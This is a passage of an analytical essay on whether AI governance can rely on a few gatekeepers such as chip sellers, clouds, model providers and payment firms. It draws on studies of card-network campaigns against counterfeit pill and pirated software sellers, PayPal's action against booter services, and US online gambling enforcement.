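# How durable is AI governance that relies on a few platforms as chokepoints?

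## What a chokepoint is and what keeps it in place

A government that wants to stop a harmful use of a technology can pursue the people responsible or press the firms those people depend on. Online, wrongdoers are hard to find and often live abroad, so governments frequently press the firms. AI governance also relies on this method. A handful of companies design the most advanced chips, rent out the largest data centres, run the strongest AI models and distribute the apps built on them, so a rule that binds those companies reaches many users at once. The method works well only while users who are refused by one company cannot easily go elsewhere.

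A chokepoint is a service that many people need, that few firms supply and that a regulator can reach. The only pharmacy in a small town is an example. Residents who need prescription medicine have to go there, the pharmacist can turn away a forged prescription, and the state can revoke the pharmacist's licence. The pharmacist is the gatekeeper, the firm or person that controls a chokepoint and can refuse service to a wrongdoer.

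The same town can illustrate the remaining terms. Coverage is the share of the targeted activity that passes through the gatekeepers a rule reaches. If one painkiller abuser in ten already buys from a street dealer, the pharmacy's coverage is 90%. Replacement cost is the money and time a blocked user needs to find a substitute, such as the bus fare and afternoon spent trying the next town. Displacement is the share of blocked activity that resumes through another service, place or method. Online, it often involves jurisdiction shopping, which means moving a business, server or account to a country whose rules are weaker or whose authorities do not cooperate. A know-your-customer check is a mandatory check of who a customer is before serving them, as when a pharmacist must see identification before handing over an opioid.

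The usual argument for regulating through intermediaries is that it costs little. MacCarthy (2010), in *What Payment Intermediaries Are Doing About Online Liability and Why It Matters*, reports the reasoning that governments cannot easily find wrongdoers on the internet, while intermediaries can monitor their own systems. Lawyers call it indirect liability when the law holds such a firm responsible for someone else's wrong. MacCarthy, a former Visa executive, accepts that payment firms can control specific illegal activities but denies that low cost settles whether the law should require them to. A legislator also has to ask why the market has not dealt with the problem, what the duty would cost and whether it is fair to impose it on a bystander.

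### Hosted models, open-weight models and the other gates

An AI model consists of a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and ordinary software that uses them to turn a request into an answer. Much of the analysis below depends on who holds the file.

A hosted model runs on its provider's servers and users receive only its answers, so the provider can monitor, limit or end its use. This control makes a shutdown like that of two Claude models in June 2026 possible. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model and change it, for instance by training it further until it stops refusing certain requests. The developer cannot see what people do with the model or recall copies of it. Diffusion lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a hosted model and its first appearance in an open-weight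 one. During this lag, the companies with hosted models control access to the capability.

Ordered roughly from hardware to customer, these are the chokepoints that matter for AI:

| Chokepoint | What the firm can see | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sellers, such as Nvidia | Who orders chips, how many, and the stated destination | A sale |
| Clouds, which rent out computing | Who rents, how much and for how long, but often not the purpose | A rental |
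| Providers of hosted models | Each request and answer, and the account behind them | A request, an account, or the whole model |
| Model hubs, websites where users share and download models, such as Hugging Face or Civitai | The files, their descriptions and the uploader, but nothing after the download | A place on the site |
| App stores | The app and its developer, but little of what users do inside it | A listing or an update |
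| Payment firms | Who pays whom, and how much | Payments to a seller |

Concentration varies along this list. In *How to Fight an Economic War*, Fishman (2026) puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market above 85%, and the combined share of four cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle) at just over 70%. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) counts computing, data, access to models and product distribution as chokepoints because large incumbents can use them to keep rivals out. It recommends more competition among computing providers and open distribution channels. If that policy succeeded, rules that rely on a few incumbents would lose coverage, so a government probably cannot have as much competition and as much coverage as it would like.

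### When a gatekeeper is worth making liable

The standard test comes from Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, an article about liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. Kraakman had accountants and lawyers in mind. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, carried the test over to the internet. In plain words, it has four conditions:

1. The misconduct is serious, and the penalties that a state can practically impose on the wrongdoers do not deter it.
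2. Private firms have too little reason of their own to stop it.
3. The gatekeeper can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else they could take their business.
4. Legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the harm to innocent customers, who may face delays, intrusive questions or mistaken refusals.

The reliability condition is the one that weakens over time. A town's only pharmacy stops meeting it when a mail-order supplier starts delivering there, even if the pharmacist is as diligent as before. So a gatekeeper law can be well founded when a legislature passes it and lose its basis some years later.

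Zittrain gives the example of Grokster, a company that distributed software for swapping files, many of them pirated. The US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster in 2005, but the ruling had no practical impact on the distribution and use of such software, because the newest file-sharing programs often had no central website or service that anyone could shut down. Zittrain expected regulators to turn next to software developers, perhaps asking them to write programs that the developers could modify or recall after users had obtained them. Open-weight models are hard to control for much the same reason, though less so, because their users still need computing power and somewhere to download the model.

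Kraakman distinguishes "bouncers", who turn people away on some simple ground, from "chaperones", who have a continuing relationship with a client and can follow what the client is doing. Payment firms and app stores act mostly as bouncers. The provider of a hosted model is closer to a chaperone because it can read the whole exchange, although it knows far less about most of its users than an accountant knows about a client.

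### Watching and cutting off

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) distinguishes two powers that a state gains by controlling a chokepoint. The state can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect"), and it can deny others access (the "chokepoint effect").

A state can use a well-placed company to gather information or cut others off only if it has legal or physical control over the hub and domestic institutions that let it give the order. Farrell and Newman show this by comparing finance with the internet. In finance, the United States and its allies could, so long as they agreed, oblige SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks send each other payment instructions, to hand over information and to exclude other countries' institutions. On the internet, American law let the government obtain information from the big American companies, but the country had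 no institutions for ordering them to cut another state out.

A provider of hosted models can both monitor and ban its own users, but the two powers conflict. A banned user may switch to an open-weight model on a private computer, where the provider cannot see what they do. Each ban therefore reduces the provider's visibility, and the loss grows as freely available models improve.

Farrell and Newman argue that growth strengthens a network's hubs, whereas Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected lopsided networks to even out as new connections filled the gaps. In Farrell and Newman's account, newcomers connect to whichever hub already has the most connections, the service becomes more valuable with each new user, and a challenger has to persuade many people to move at the same time. SWIFT served about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977, and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries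 by 2016. Farrell and Newman allow that such networks may change in the longer term, and they exempt commodities that have many suppliers and need no shared network.

A payment card is useful because shops everywhere accept it, and an app store is useful because it has both developers and customers. An open-weight model works just as well if nobody else has a copy. The lock-in that protects card networks and app stores should therefore do much less to protect companies that sell access to hosted models. They are gatekeepers mostly because their models are better than any that people can download, so the thing to measure is the diffusion lag, or how long downloadable models take to catch up.

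### How use weakens a chokepoint

Each time a state cuts somebody off, others learn that it could happen to them. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, American sanctions barred Russian firms from parts of the US financial system. China was not the target, but in 2015 it launched its own payment system, CIPS. Fishman says CIPS now has roughly 1,700 participating institutions in more than 120 countries. It is much smaller than SWIFT, but Fishman sees it as insurance that China could expand quickly if it lost access to the dollar.

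A cut-off does drive users away, but only if they have somewhere safer to go. Fishman notes that the dollar's share of international payments rose in the three years after the G7 countries froze the reserves of Russia's central bank in 2022. The euro, the pound and the yen looked just as easy to use as weapons, so moving to them offered no protection.

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models this process mathematically. In the simplest version, banks in each country can make payments through a global service, which a dominant power controls, and a home alternative. Each service works better as more banks use it. The dominant power threatens to withdraw the global service from any bank that doesn't meet its demands, but a bank will refuse if complying would leave it worse off than losing access. Power in the model is therefore how much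 better off a bank is with access than without it.

Other governments anticipate the demands, so they subsidise the home alternative and restrict use of the global service to make exclusion less harmful. In the simplest version, every country cuts its ties completely and is worse off than if there had been neither coercion nor defences against it. The dominant power can do better by committing in advance to coerce less, which gives other countries less reason to leave.

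A gatekeeper's power does not fall in proportion to its market share. Clayton and colleagues argue that the difference between controlling 95% and 85% of an input is large, because the extra 10% gives a medium-sized economy a workable alternative. This can be illustrated with constant elasticity of substitution, a formula economists often use for inputs that partly replace one another. In its basic form, when a buyer loses a supplier that took a share s of its spending on an input, the cost of that input is multiplied by (1 − s)^(−1/(ε − 1)), where ε measures how easily one supplier's product replaces another's. If we assume for simplicity that ε is 3, a cut-off multiplies the buyer's costs by about 4.5 if the supplier had 95% of the spending, by 2.6 if it had 85%, and by 1.8 if it had 70%. Losing the first ten points of share therefore weakens the threat of a cut-off more than losing the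 next fifteen, and a gatekeeper can lose much of its power while its market share still looks dominant.

Chokepoints are probably less effective at controlling misuse than this suggests. Wrongdoers are usually a small part of a market, so a rival with 5% of the ordinary customers may be able to serve all of them. The model's advice about restraint also applies only partly here. Countries in the model build alternatives because they fear coercion, whereas developers publish open-weight models for other reasons and would continue to do so however gently the providers of hosted models treated their users.

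### Five questions for every case

The cases that follow range from counterfeit pills to advanced chips. The same five questions apply to each of them.

1. How much of the activity does the gate cover? The figure that counts is the share of the misuse, which can be far lower than the gatekeeper's share of ordinary customers.

2. What does a replacement cost? Early in 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its medical masks from China, which looked like a chokepoint until American factories quadrupled their output of N95 masks within a year. A rare-earth mine, by contrast, typically takes nine years to reach production. Fishman uses the pair to show that a dominant share gives little leverage where substitutes come quickly.

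3. Can the gatekeeper recognise misuse? A chip seller sees an order and has to guess at the purpose. The provider of a hosted model sees the request itself, yet a question about a flaw in some piece of software may read the same whether the person asking wants to repair the flaw or exploit it.

4. Does the gatekeeper want to act? Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, observes that gatekeepers usually do not benefit from the misconduct they could prevent. Where a firm earns a fee on every transaction, or draws its visitors with the very material a regulator objects to, that no longer holds.

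5. Will courts, voters and other countries accept the control? Private gatekeepers, as Laidlaw points out, take on public roles without the norms of public service that bind officials, and *The New Gatekeepers*, on private firms as public enforcers, describes the danger as "an expansive area of unaccountable authority". Courts can end an arrangement outright. In 2004 a federal court held that a law requiring internet providers to block websites with child pornography violated the First Amendment, a case MacCarthy cites. Foreign governments can retaliate, since other powers, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Weaponized World Economy*, now have chokepoints of their own.

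The answers about coverage and replacement combine in a simple formula:

reduction in misuse = coverage × (1 − displacement)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule covers gatekeepers who carry 95% of some misuse. They block all of it, but 80% of the blocked activity resumes elsewhere, so misuse falls by 19% (0.95 × 0.20). If a rule covered only 50% of the misuse but just 20% of the blocked activity resumed, misuse would fall by 40% (0.50 × 0.80). Both reductions would be half as large if the gatekeepers missed half of the misuse passing through them.

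Displacement also takes time, as blocked users look for alternatives and tell each other what they find. If 30% of the blocked activity had resumed after a month and 80% after a year, the rule with 95% coverage would be cutting misuse by about two-thirds at one month but by only 19% at one year. An evaluation that stopped after the first month would therefore overstate the rule's lasting effect.

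## Card networks against counterfeit pills and software

In 2010 much spam email advertised counterfeit Viagra, pirated software and fake watches. The buyers were mostly ordinary people in Western countries who expected to pay by card, so the sellers needed Visa or MasterCard. Over the next two years, brand owners and the card networks tried to cut the sellers off from card payments. A group of computer scientists repeatedly bought the goods and recorded which banks took the money. Their records show what blocked sellers did next.

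### How a card payment works

An online card payment involves at least five parties. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, describe the sequence:

1. The cardholder types a card number into the merchant's website.
2. The merchant sends the number and the price to its acquiring bank, which accepts card payments on the merchant's behalf.
3. The acquiring bank passes the request over the card network, such as Visa's.
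4. The issuing bank, which gave the customer the card, checks the account and approves or refuses.
5. About a day later the acquiring bank collects the money from the issuing bank, and in time it pays the merchant.

The acquiring bank carries most of the risk. Customers can dispute a payment many months later, and if the merchant has vanished, the acquiring bank has to cover the refund. Many banks therefore turn away online pharmacies altogether. Payment firms that cater to risky merchants might charge 10% or more of each sale for card processing, while an ordinary shop might pay less than 2%. These firms also commonly hold back a tenth of the merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days as a reserve against refunds and fines. If someone complains that the merchant is a criminal, the merchant can lose the whole reserve.

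A seller of fake pills needed an acquiring bank that would knowingly or carelessly take it on, and few banks would. The seller did not need advance approval from the customer's bank and did not deal directly with Visa.

### Three banks for 95% of the spam

For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam between August and October 2010. They visited the sites and sorted those selling medicines, replica luxury goods and software by the business behind them. They found that most spammers were advertisers working on commission for an affiliate programme, which supplied the shop pages, took the payments, arranged delivery and typically paid the spammer 30–50% of each sale.

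The researchers then placed over 100 orders. They could trace the payments for 76 of them, and those payments went through only 13 acquiring banks. When each programme is weighted by how much spam advertised it, three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the goods. One of them, Azerigazbank in Azerbaijan, accounted for more than 60%. The weighting assumes that every site in a programme used the same bank as the site where the researchers shopped, an assumption that held with two small exceptions.

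Banks were harder for spammers to replace than domain registrars. Domain registration was also concentrated, and a single Russian registrar, a company that sells web addresses, had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains. But a spammer who lost a domain could buy another for a dollar or less and be back online within minutes. Opening a new merchant account took days or weeks of checks, and McCoy and colleagues add that a seller who lost an account could forfeit hundreds of thousands of dollars in reserves. When Levchenko and colleagues kept ordering for another four months, many programmes had changed banks but only one new bank appeared, because the sellers were rotating among the few banks that would accept them.

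Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American issuing banks refuse certain kinds of payment to blacklisted banks. A few test purchases would keep the list current, and adding a bank to it would take less time than a seller needed to find another bank. Brand owners and the card networks instead acted on the sellers' own banks, one account at a time.

### What happened after a complaint

Visa's contracts forbid merchants from selling goods that are illegal in the customer's country. In June 2011 Visa classed online pharmacies as high-risk, demanded more of the banks that served them and raised its fines. A brand owner could now buy its own product from a suspicious site, trace the payment and complain to Visa. Visa would then warn the acquiring bank, which handles the merchant's card payments. The bank had to contest the complaint or act against the merchant, or it would face escalating fines.

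McCoy and colleagues followed 40 sales programmes through this campaign, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling software. They attempted 676 orders over two years, 429 of them successfully, and obtained the dates of about 170 complaints. In all but a few cases, an account that drew a complaint disappeared from their data within 30 days.

The harder matter is what the programmes did afterwards. The researchers took every merchant account that had gone out of use, 48 with complaints and 185 without, and looked at the next purchase from the same programme. These are their counts, with purchases at the same bank combined whether the account was new or old:

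| Next purchase | Medicines, no complaint | Medicines, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bank | 49 (35%) | 3 (9%) | 18 (41%) | 2 (13%) |
| Different bank | 66 (47%) | 25 (78%) | 18 (41%) | 8 (50%) |
| No further purchase succeeded | 26 (18%) | 4 (13%) | 8 (18%) | 6 (38%) |

Complaints clearly pushed sellers out of their banks. For drugs and software combined, the next purchase went through the same bank about 11% of the time after a complaint and 36% of the time without one, a difference too large to attribute to chance. It is much less clear whether complaints stopped the selling. Among software sellers, purchases ended in 38% of cases after a complaint and 18% otherwise. Among drug sellers, they ended slightly less often after a complaint, 13% against 18%.

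Those percentages come from six software accounts and four drug accounts. If complaints had no effect on whether software sellers stopped, and the accounts were independent, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur about one time in nine. Brand owners also chose which accounts to complain about, so the complaints were not random. The comparison accounts had closed too, perhaps because too many customers had demanded refunds. Some purchases may have "failed" only because the seller had spotted the researchers.

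The table probably also understates what happened to the software sellers. A programme that lost three accounts in a row and then gave up would appear as two moves and one stop, so pursuing a programme more persistently would add more moves to the count.

### Why the software sellers collapsed

In November 2011 one large software company began complaining about every merchant account it could find that took payments for pirated copies of its products, including new accounts that sellers opened. Stefan Savage, one of the researchers, told Krebs on Security (2012), a news site about computer crime, that the company "went after everything" so quickly that it all but shut down the trade, including sales of other companies' software. Late that month, one programme told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and it was closing while it looked for another. A Russian-language forum member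 wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era", using the trade's name for pirated brand software. A week later the same person reported that all the programmes had closed.

McCoy and colleagues' explanation is that the company changed what banks could expect. A bank that specialises in risky merchants can tolerate an occasional fine if the account is still profitable. But any bank that accepted a software pirate could expect a complaint within weeks, so even the specialists had no reason to take the business.

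The campaign may not explain the whole collapse, because a Latvian bank that several of the software sellers used failed at about the same time, for unrelated reasons. Two programmes also survived by dropping the complaining company's products and continuing to pirate other companies' software. They could do this because only a trademark's owner could complain, and the other owners did not organise in time. The published purchases run only to mid-2012, about eight months after the campaign began, which is too short a period to show whether the trade recovered later. Only the sale of pirated software by card collapsed. People could still get free copies through file-sharing programs, where there was no payment to block.

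The drug sellers faced scattered complaints, and their business was larger, more profitable and better prepared. Some programmes paid more to keep accounts at several banks so that they could keep selling if they lost one. Even so, the manager of one pharmacy programme wrote in June 2012 that Visa had been fining programmes $25,000 for each domain that offered certain branded drugs, and that every sizeable programme had paid hundreds of thousands of dollars. In replies to readers under the Krebs article, Savage put such programmes' net revenue at only 10–20% of sales, which leaves little room for fines, and said that two of them had basically shut down. The 13% in the table is therefore a poor measure of the harm to drug sellers, although most of them did find another bank.

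### Hiding from the test buyers

A complaint required a test purchase, so sellers tried to screen out test buyers. Some telephoned new customers before charging them. Others demanded identity documents or a prescription, or served only people who had bought before. These measures were expensive. After one programme began asking for photo identification, an affiliate complained that only about 10% of orders were going through. Several pharmacies replaced brand names with generic ones, hoping to avoid complaints from trademark owners, at the risk that customers would not recognise the product.

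Sellers also began to disguise their line of business, which every card payment identifies with a code. When the study started in 2010, close to 90% of the pharmacy payments carried the correct code, since Visa punished mislabelling heavily. Visa then named the pharmacy codes in its new rules, and by the last two months of the data, nearly 70% of the payments carried a false code, such as the one for a grocer's. Other sellers ran their sales through the account of an unrelated business. McCoy and colleagues regard these arrangements as more fragile than an honest account, because many banks close them as soon as they find out, even if no trademark owner has complained. But the new rules also meant that Visa and the banks could mostly no longer tell from the code which merchants were pharmacies.

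Disguising these sellers became a service industry. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* (McCoy, 2016) describes "rogue payment facilitators" who obtain accounts for sellers of counterfeits, filter out suspected test buyers and share blacklists of them. In 2011 each programme had to win over a bank directly or through an ordinary go-between. Once specialists keep a stock of shell companies and accounts, a blocked seller can buy a replacement from them, and they can spread the cost over many clients. McCoy still thought payments were a good place to intervene. In APWG's *New York University Scientists Trace Cybercrime Banking Networks*, a report from a 2018 conference on electronic crime, McCoy observed that fake companies and bank accounts remained far harder to replace than a website.

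### When the bank is too valuable to punish

A few years later, luxury brands hired McCoy to trace counterfeit handbags and headphones. The result was very similar to that of 2010, with 97% of more than 300 purchases leading to three banks, the Bank of China, the Bank of Communications and the Agricultural Bank of China. According to Michigan Public's *How Major Chinese Banks Help Sell Knock-Offs* (2016), brands complained to Visa, Visa complained to the banks and the banks closed the accounts. But this time the sellers reappeared, often with the same web address and the same bank.

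Visa was fining banks between $5,000 and $200,000 for illegal transactions. McCoy thought it could not push three of the largest banks in China much harder, because they also had enormous legitimate business and gave Visa access to a huge market. The threat of expulsion might frighten a small bank in Baku or Riga, but it was hardly credible against banks of that size. American courts also had trouble getting Chinese banks to cooperate. A federal judge fined the Bank of China for refusing to name customers who sold fake Gucci bags, and the bank appealed on privacy grounds. The Los Angeles Times (2015) reported that Chinese banks had sometimes disclosed such information before but were enforcing secrecy rules more tightly.

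Three banks carried 95% of the traffic in 2010 and three carried 97% a few years later, but in the second case the card network had strong commercial reasons to keep those banks.

Brand owners measure their success differently, by counting closed accounts. Their trade association, the International AntiCounterfeiting Coalition (IACC), runs the portal through which members report sellers to the payment firms. According to IACC's *RogueBlock* page, the programme has closed over 5,000 merchant accounts and affected more than 200,000 websites. The number of closures could rise even if just as many counterfeits reached customers, because a seller who kept opening new accounts and losing them would be counted each time.

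### PayPal and attacks for hire

*Booted* (Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, 2017) studies a different trade and comes closer to measuring the misuse itself. A "booter" is a website that charges a subscription to flood other websites with traffic until they stop working. The paper examines the leaked records of vDOS, a large booter that earned more than $597,000 in two years and launched 915,000 attacks. In 2015, researchers posing as customers of vDOS and other booters identified the PayPal accounts that took the money, and PayPal started seizing them.

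According to monthly figures in Krebs on Security (2017), vDOS took an average of $28,523 a month through PayPal in the five months before August 2015. That August, PayPal income fell by $12,458, or 44%, while Bitcoin payments rose by $6,360, or 71%, making up about half of the loss. If both changes are measured from the same five months, combined income from the two sources fell by only about 16%.

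But the decline continued. From September vDOS tried other card processors. These brought in $18,167 in the first month but only $1,700 by June 2016, probably because each processor closed the account once it learned what the business was. Total monthly revenue fell from a peak of over $42,000 just before PayPal acted to just over $20,000, nearly all of it in Bitcoin. Attacks fell from slightly under 100,000 a month to slightly under 60,000.

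The formula from the previous section fits these numbers fairly well. PayPal had supplied about three-quarters of vDOS's income, and by the end other payments had replaced roughly 40% of that, so income should have fallen by a little under half (0.76 × 0.60 ≈ 0.46). An evaluation after one month would have understated the lasting effect, because the first substitutes were also regulated firms that could close vDOS's accounts. Bitcoin was the only substitute for which no one could do this.

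Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, in *Undermining Cybercrime*, used the same records to show that people who had paid vDOS through regulated firms were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin. Most left instead, so much of the growth in Bitcoin income presumably came from other people. Similarly, Krebs on Security (2015) had earlier reported that 2% of those who signed up at a booter that took only Bitcoin went on to pay, compared with 15% and 23% at two that accepted PayPal.

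Savage made a similar argument about pills in 2012, writing that sales fell about tenfold when pharmacies lost Visa and offered unfamiliar ways to pay. Savage expected exceptions where the buyer was frightened, as with ransom demands, or badly wanted the product, as with opioids. How easily a seller can replace card payments therefore depends on the customer as well as the technology. Anyone on the internet could use Bitcoin in 2015, but learning how was enough trouble to deter someone with a passing wish to knock a rival offline. That trouble would not have deterred a determined extortionist, and it deters fewer people as they get used to Bitcoin. Booters still operate, and their customers often pay in cryptocurrency.

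The 40% fall in attacks covers only vDOS, which is a major limitation because some of the customers who left may have gone to a competitor. PayPal was also closing other booters' accounts, which made switching harder, but vDOS's records cannot show how many attacks its former customers bought elsewhere.

### Agreements that no legislature passed

No statute required most of this. Brand owners, payment firms and the White House's coordinator for intellectual property began negotiating in 2010. In June 2011 Visa, MasterCard, American Express, Discover and PayPal agreed on best practices for withdrawing service from sites that sold counterfeit or pirated goods, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq. In January 2012, millions of people joined an online protest against the Stop Online Piracy Act, a bill that would have given copyright and trademark owners more power over the internet,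 and its sponsors withdrew it.

Drawing on extensive interviews, Tusikov argues in *Chokepoints* (2016) that the protesters won less than they thought. A small group of corporations put much of the bill into effect through "secret, handshake agreements", with the tacit backing of the American and other governments. Large internet firms thus became regulators on behalf of powerful rights owners, without the democratic accountability that a law would have brought. *Revenue Chokepoints*, Tusikov's chapter on payment and advertising firms, stresses how hard it is for a website to replace Visa, MasterCard and PayPal once all three have withdrawn.

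Stacey Dogan, writing in Jotwell about an article by the legal scholar Annemarie Bridy, notes that nothing in the arrangement appeared to require a payment firm to ask how much of a merchant's business was lawful before cutting the merchant off. Dogan worries that a firm would find it cheaper to drop a doubtful merchant than to investigate. Dogan also notes that the government produced no documents when someone requested records of the negotiations, and that no court would ever rule on what the agreement meant, because it was voluntary and not even a contract.

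The card networks and brand owners have a reasonable defense. Visa's rules already banned illegal sales, so the complaints enforced terms that every acquiring bank had accepted, and a bank could contest a complaint it thought mistaken. In the Michigan Public report, a lawyer who litigates against counterfeiters compared going after websites individually to "holding the ocean back with a broom". A court order might not have helped either. Levchenko and colleagues were unsure whether selling the goods was illegal in some of the banks' countries. Visa's contracts held banks everywhere to the law of the customer's country, so sellers gained much less from shopping for a lenient jurisdiction. Dogan accepts that a narrowly drawn system might reduce counterfeiting efficiently, but doubts that anyone could test whether this one did more good than harm.

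Informality may have helped the arrangement last, because opponents had no statute to challenge in court. It also left merchants whom banks dropped by mistake with no obvious place to appeal. Merchants selling fake Viagra drew limited sympathy, but law-abiding businesses drew much more when payment firms cut them off.

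## Payment bans on gambling, WikiLeaks and lawful adult content

Payment firms could refuse online poker sites, WikiLeaks, and sellers of pornography and video games as easily as they refused sellers of counterfeit pills, but these refusals drew far more opposition, from courts, foreign governments and eventually the White House. Hardly anyone defends selling counterfeit pills, but Britain allowed online poker while American prosecutors treated it as a crime. No court had convicted WikiLeaks of anything when payment firms stopped processing its donations, and most of the pornography and video games that later lost card payments were lawful.

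### How a bank blocks a bet

Some American banks were refusing gambling payments well before Congress required it. In 2002 New York's attorney general pressed Citigroup and other card issuers to stop these payments, and the card networks had already developed a way to identify them. Gambling merchants have the business code 7995, and a separate marker shows whether a sale took place online. MacCarthy explains that the issuing bank can decline any payment request marked as both gambling and online. An American bank could therefore refuse payment for a bet while a British bank approved one on the same site.

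Gambling sites had an incentive to disguise their line of business. The card networks made test purchases to find sites using false merchant codes. MacCarthy describes this as slow manual work that could never end, because the sites would go back to miscoding as soon as the checks stopped.

The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act, which became law in October 2006, made it a crime for a gambling business to knowingly accept most forms of payment for unlawful online bets. It also required payment firms to have procedures for blocking those payments. But as the Congressional Research Service's *Remote Gambling* (2012) points out, the Act did not outlaw online gambling or clarify the older laws that prosecutors relied on. Banks had to work out which bets were unlawful.

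A federal statute appeared to allow online bets on horse races, but the Justice Department maintained that they were illegal. Code 7995 covered both lawful and unlawful bets, and the regulations protected banks from liability if they blocked a lawful one, so the safe course for a bank was to refuse every payment with that code.

### The listed companies left and the private ones stayed

Online gambling brought in $13 billion worldwide in 2005, half of it from the United States, according to *Risky Business* (Laffey, 2008). Fourteen companies that ran or serviced gambling sites for Americans had listed on the London Stock Exchange. The largest, PartyGaming, earned 71% of its revenue from Americans and had once been worth more than British Airways.

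Before the president had signed the bill, PartyGaming announced that it would stop taking real-money bets from Americans (Mark, 2006, *Gambling Sites Folding U.S. Hand*). Its shares lost 58% in a day. The fourteen companies had been worth £9.5 billion in June 2006, and a year later those still trading were worth about £3 billion.

Payment blocking can't have caused this exodus, because banks did not have to comply with the regulations until mid-2010. The listed companies left because the United States had other ways to put pressure on them. In the summer of 2006 it had arrested executives of two of them as they changed planes at American airports, and a company that openly broke American law could not keep its London listing.

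The law drove out the most transparent companies, and their customers moved to the least transparent ones, privately owned rivals with no stock market listing to lose. American traffic to gambling sites fell by 27% in the first month, but by June 2007 Laffey found large increases at PokerStars, Full Tilt Poker and UltimateBet, which had all stayed. Gambling and the Law's *PartyPoker Bets $105 Million on Return to U.S* compares their luck to that of a car seller after General Motors and Toyota have left the country. In October 2007 UltimateBet was still advising Americans to pay by Visa or MasterCard.

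### Jewelry, golf balls and a bank in Utah

In 2010 MacCarthy expected the coding system to end most online gambling by customers of American banks. In April 2011, federal prosecutors charged eleven people connected with PokerStars, Full Tilt and Absolute Poker. *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Charges Principals of Three Largest Internet Poker Companies* (2011), the prosecutors' press release, describes how the three companies had allegedly kept billions of dollars moving through American banks.

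At first, prosecutors said, the companies hired payment processors who invented hundreds of online shops, supposedly selling things like jewelry and golf balls, and opened bank accounts in the shops' names. Banks kept finding and closing these accounts. By late 2009 the companies had turned to investing in small banks in financial trouble. The vice chairman of SunFirst Bank in Utah allegedly agreed to process poker payments in return for a $10 million investment and a $20,000 bonus for himself. One processor's associate boasted that they were looking to buy three or four banks.

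PokerStars settled the allegations against it in 2012 for $731 million without admitting wrongdoing, and several of the individuals pleaded guilty. The pill sellers had also used false codes and shell companies, but buying into a bank costs far more. The poker companies could afford it because they kept a cut of almost every hand.

The indictments cut off American players, which the payment rules had not done. Prosecutors seized the companies' web addresses and restrained about 76 bank accounts in 14 countries. The U.S. Department of Justice then made agreements with PokerStars and Full Tilt that let Americans withdraw their money but not make new deposits. Players in other countries could keep playing.

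Americans spent $2.6 billion on gambling websites in 2012, out of $33 billion worldwide, according to an AFP story carried by Tengrinews, *Americans spent $2.6 bn gambling online in 2012*. In 2005 they had accounted for half of a $13 billion world market, so their spending fell by about 60% while the world market more than doubled. The two estimates may not count the same things, and the later one comes from a study for the casino industry's trade association, which wanted Congress to regulate online betting. Still, the drop is large enough to cast doubt on Laffey's 2008 conclusion that prohibition does not work. Prohibition seems to have worked fairly well for a few years, in large part because of action by prosecutors.

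### Licensing, and what it left offshore

In December 2011 the Justice Department announced that the main federal statute it had used against online gambling covered only sports betting. Nevada, Delaware and New Jersey soon legalised other online games, hoping for tax revenue, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *New Jersey, Nevada and Delaware Closer to Jackpot with Online Betting* (2013). In 2018 the Supreme Court struck down the federal law that had stopped most states from allowing sports betting. SoloAzar's *US casino gaming industry hits $78 billion record in 2025, AGA reports* puts 2025 revenue at over $10 billion for lawful online casinos in seven states and $16.89 billion for commercial sports betting.

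Unlike payment blocking alone, licensing gives gamblers a reason to stay with companies that the state can supervise, but offshore sites have survived. The trade association estimates that in the year to June 2025 Americans bet about $84 billion on sports illegally and $172 billion legally. Legal Sports Report's *Illegal Sports Betting Share Falling As Legal Market Grows* notes that the illegal share fell from 40% in 2022 to 33%, although the illegal total grew by about $20 billion. Nobody can check these numbers, because offshore sites don't publish accounts. *Completely Made Up Numbers*, an article on GamblingHarm.org, observes that the legal industry uses the estimates to lobby for more legal betting.

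The 2006 act is still in force, but the government has made little use of it lately. In an August 2025 letter, state attorneys general complained that federal action against offshore sites had been "extremely limited" since 2013 (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025). They asked the Justice Department to start using its powers under the act to block payments.

### Antigua wins at the WTO and collects nothing

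Online gambling was Antigua's second-largest employer, after tourism. In 2003 Antigua complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that American law shut its companies out. According to Wohl's *The Antigua-United States Online Gambling Dispute* (2009), the WTO decided that a 1994 American promise to open its market in "other recreational services" included online gambling, which barely existed when American negotiators made the promise. The United States replied that its laws protected public morals. The WTO's appeals body accepted that they could be necessary for that purpose, but ruled against the United States because some American companies could take online bets on horse races.

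The United States missed the deadline for changing its laws. In 2007 it withdrew the promise instead, becoming the first WTO member to respond to a ruling in that way. It compensated the European Union, Japan, Canada and Australia with commitments in areas such as postal services and warehousing. Antigua asked to suspend $3.4 billion a year of its obligations to protect American copyrights, patents and trademarks. The arbitrator allowed $21 million a year, counting only the bets on horses.

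That sum limits how far Antigua may retaliate. *Statement Internet Gambling*, from the American trade office (USTR), stresses that it is not a fine. Antigua held out for a settlement, and the Jamaica Observer (2025) reported that it had still received nothing. An Antiguan official thought a settlement might take another generation. The ruling cost the United States very little, but the complainant had only about 70,000 people. The European Union could have retaliated on a scale that American companies would have noticed.

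### The WikiLeaks blockade

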